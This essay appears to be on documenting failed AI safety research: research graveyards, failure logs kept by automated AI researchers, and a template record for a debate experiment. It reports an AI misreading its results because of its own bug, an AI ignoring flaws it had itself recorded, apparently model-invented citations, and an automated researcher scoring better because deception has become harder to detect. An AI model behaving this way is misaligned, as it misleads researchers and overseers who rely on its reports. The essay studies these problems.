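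Researchers can also narrow the scope of an old failure without a new model, as Jørgensen and Hansen did for steering with sparse autoencoders by choosing the latents more carefully. Some failures are much less likely to go out of date. The limit that Li and colleagues proved will apply to any future model as long as its assumptions hold, whereas the results for the Qwen3-4B judge may not apply even to another small model released a few months later.

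### Inactive projects and unreliable entries

A researcher looking for failed techniques might start with the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, which has a "graveyard" of research agendas known to be inactive. But an entry there doesn't show that anybody tested the idea and found that it failed. People may have stopped working on it because they lost their funding, changed jobs, merged the work into another project or even solved the problem.

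The amount of work in an area is no better as a sign of success. The review lists 44 outputs under sparse coding, which includes sparse autoencoders, even though the review covers the year in which Google DeepMind made sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

The review gives more useful information about many active agendas. Its entry on unlearning explains how the work is supposed to make AI safer, estimates that the equivalent of 10 to 50 people work on it full-time, and cites a paper arguing that existing evaluations are inconclusive. Similar details would make the graveyard more useful, especially if each entry listed who had stopped working on the agenda and why.

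The compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some contain mistakes. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose work the review covers, pointed out that three of the outputs listed in the company's entry had working links but invented titles. The entry also named a critique that didn't seem to exist and gave what looked like a placeholder web address for it. The commenter suspected that a language model had made up the titles and the critique. These mistakes were in the section on active research, not in the graveyard, but similar ones in a record of failures could be harder to notice, because researchers who read that a technique failed may avoid it and never look for the invented paper.

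### Failure logs for automated researchers

AI systems that do research can run far more experiments than a person could, so they will also produce far more failures. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which Anthropic published in August 2026, scored methods by the share of the gap between a baseline and perfect performance that they closed. Such a score can help an automated researcher choose between two methods, but it doesn't show why the worse one failed or whether a small change would fix it.

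The best examples of how automated researchers use their failures come from outside safety research. *The Life of a Negative Result*, a 2026 blog post, describes an experiment by the company Prime Intellect in which 18 AI models tried to train another model in fewer steps. They made 153 attempts, the longest lasting 8.7 days. According to the post, the models had similar ideas but differed in how they ran and interpreted their experiments.

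Grok 4.5 twice rejected a promising change because of a programming error it had introduced itself. If a log had recorded only "tried twice, no improvement", the idea would have looked worse after each attempt. Opus 5 retried a setting that had not helped earlier, after other parts of the training method had changed, and got its best result so far. Successes can also go out of date. A model called K3 removed two additions that had once helped but no longer did.

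The post also describes an attempt to make progress on the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics. After all 650 of its first conjectures failed, the system wrote a detailed record of 106 candidates, including why each had failed and what would justify trying it again. It read this record before starting the second round.

A system can also record a fault and then do nothing about it. In another experiment described in the post, researchers asked an AI to investigate the questions behind two unpublished papers. In one case, the AI recorded two serious flaws in its approach in its notes, but it had settled on that approach with 110 of its 120 hours left and never reconsidered it. The people who wrote the original papers recommended rejecting both of the AI's papers.

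Failure logs look useful in these accounts, but the accounts don't show that the logs caused the better results, because a more capable model may keep better notes and also do better research for other reasons. A fairer test, proposed in the post, would run the same model on the same task with and without rules for recording and revisiting its failures. The Prime Intellect task was also easier to learn from than most safety research, because the models could see their scores as they worked. In safety research, an automated researcher trying to prevent deception may get a better score because the deception has become harder to detect.

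### What a reusable record contains

Elasky and colleagues end their report with a short list of things that didn't work. They abandoned a version of debate in which both sides proposed answers, because the debaters had no incentive to respond to each other. They also dropped several datasets because the answer keys were unreliable or the models already scored as well as the keys allowed. These explanations can save another team some time, although a fuller record would include how long each attempt took and which models it used.

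A complete record doesn't have to be long. The one below describes Guan and Hou's experiment:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Technique | Prover-estimator debate, with training for both models |
| Models and date | Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters; published June 2026 |
| Standard of success | More accurate probabilities from the estimator and higher rewards for the prover |
| Baseline | The same kind of debate without training |
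| Effort spent | Up to 100 rounds of training for the smallest model; 120 rounds over four days for the largest |
| Suspected cause | A mismatch between incentives and learning, small models, incoherent claims or unreliable grading |
| Conditions for trying again | Reliable grading, coherent smaller claims and an estimator that gives accurate probabilities before joint training begins |

A record should keep the suspected cause separate from the measurements, because the suspected cause is the part most likely to be wrong. Grok 4.5's explanation for its measurements was wrong, though the measurements themselves may have been accurate. If the record also links to the code, someone else can look for the error.

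The conditions for retrying a failed experiment should be specific enough for another person to check. "Try again with better models" is too vague because it would apply to almost any failure. Guan and Hou suggest first measuring how often the grader agrees with itself, then training the estimator alone until its probabilities improve on new claims, and testing hidden flaws only once joint training is stable. A team with a larger model could complete the first two steps before running another full experiment.
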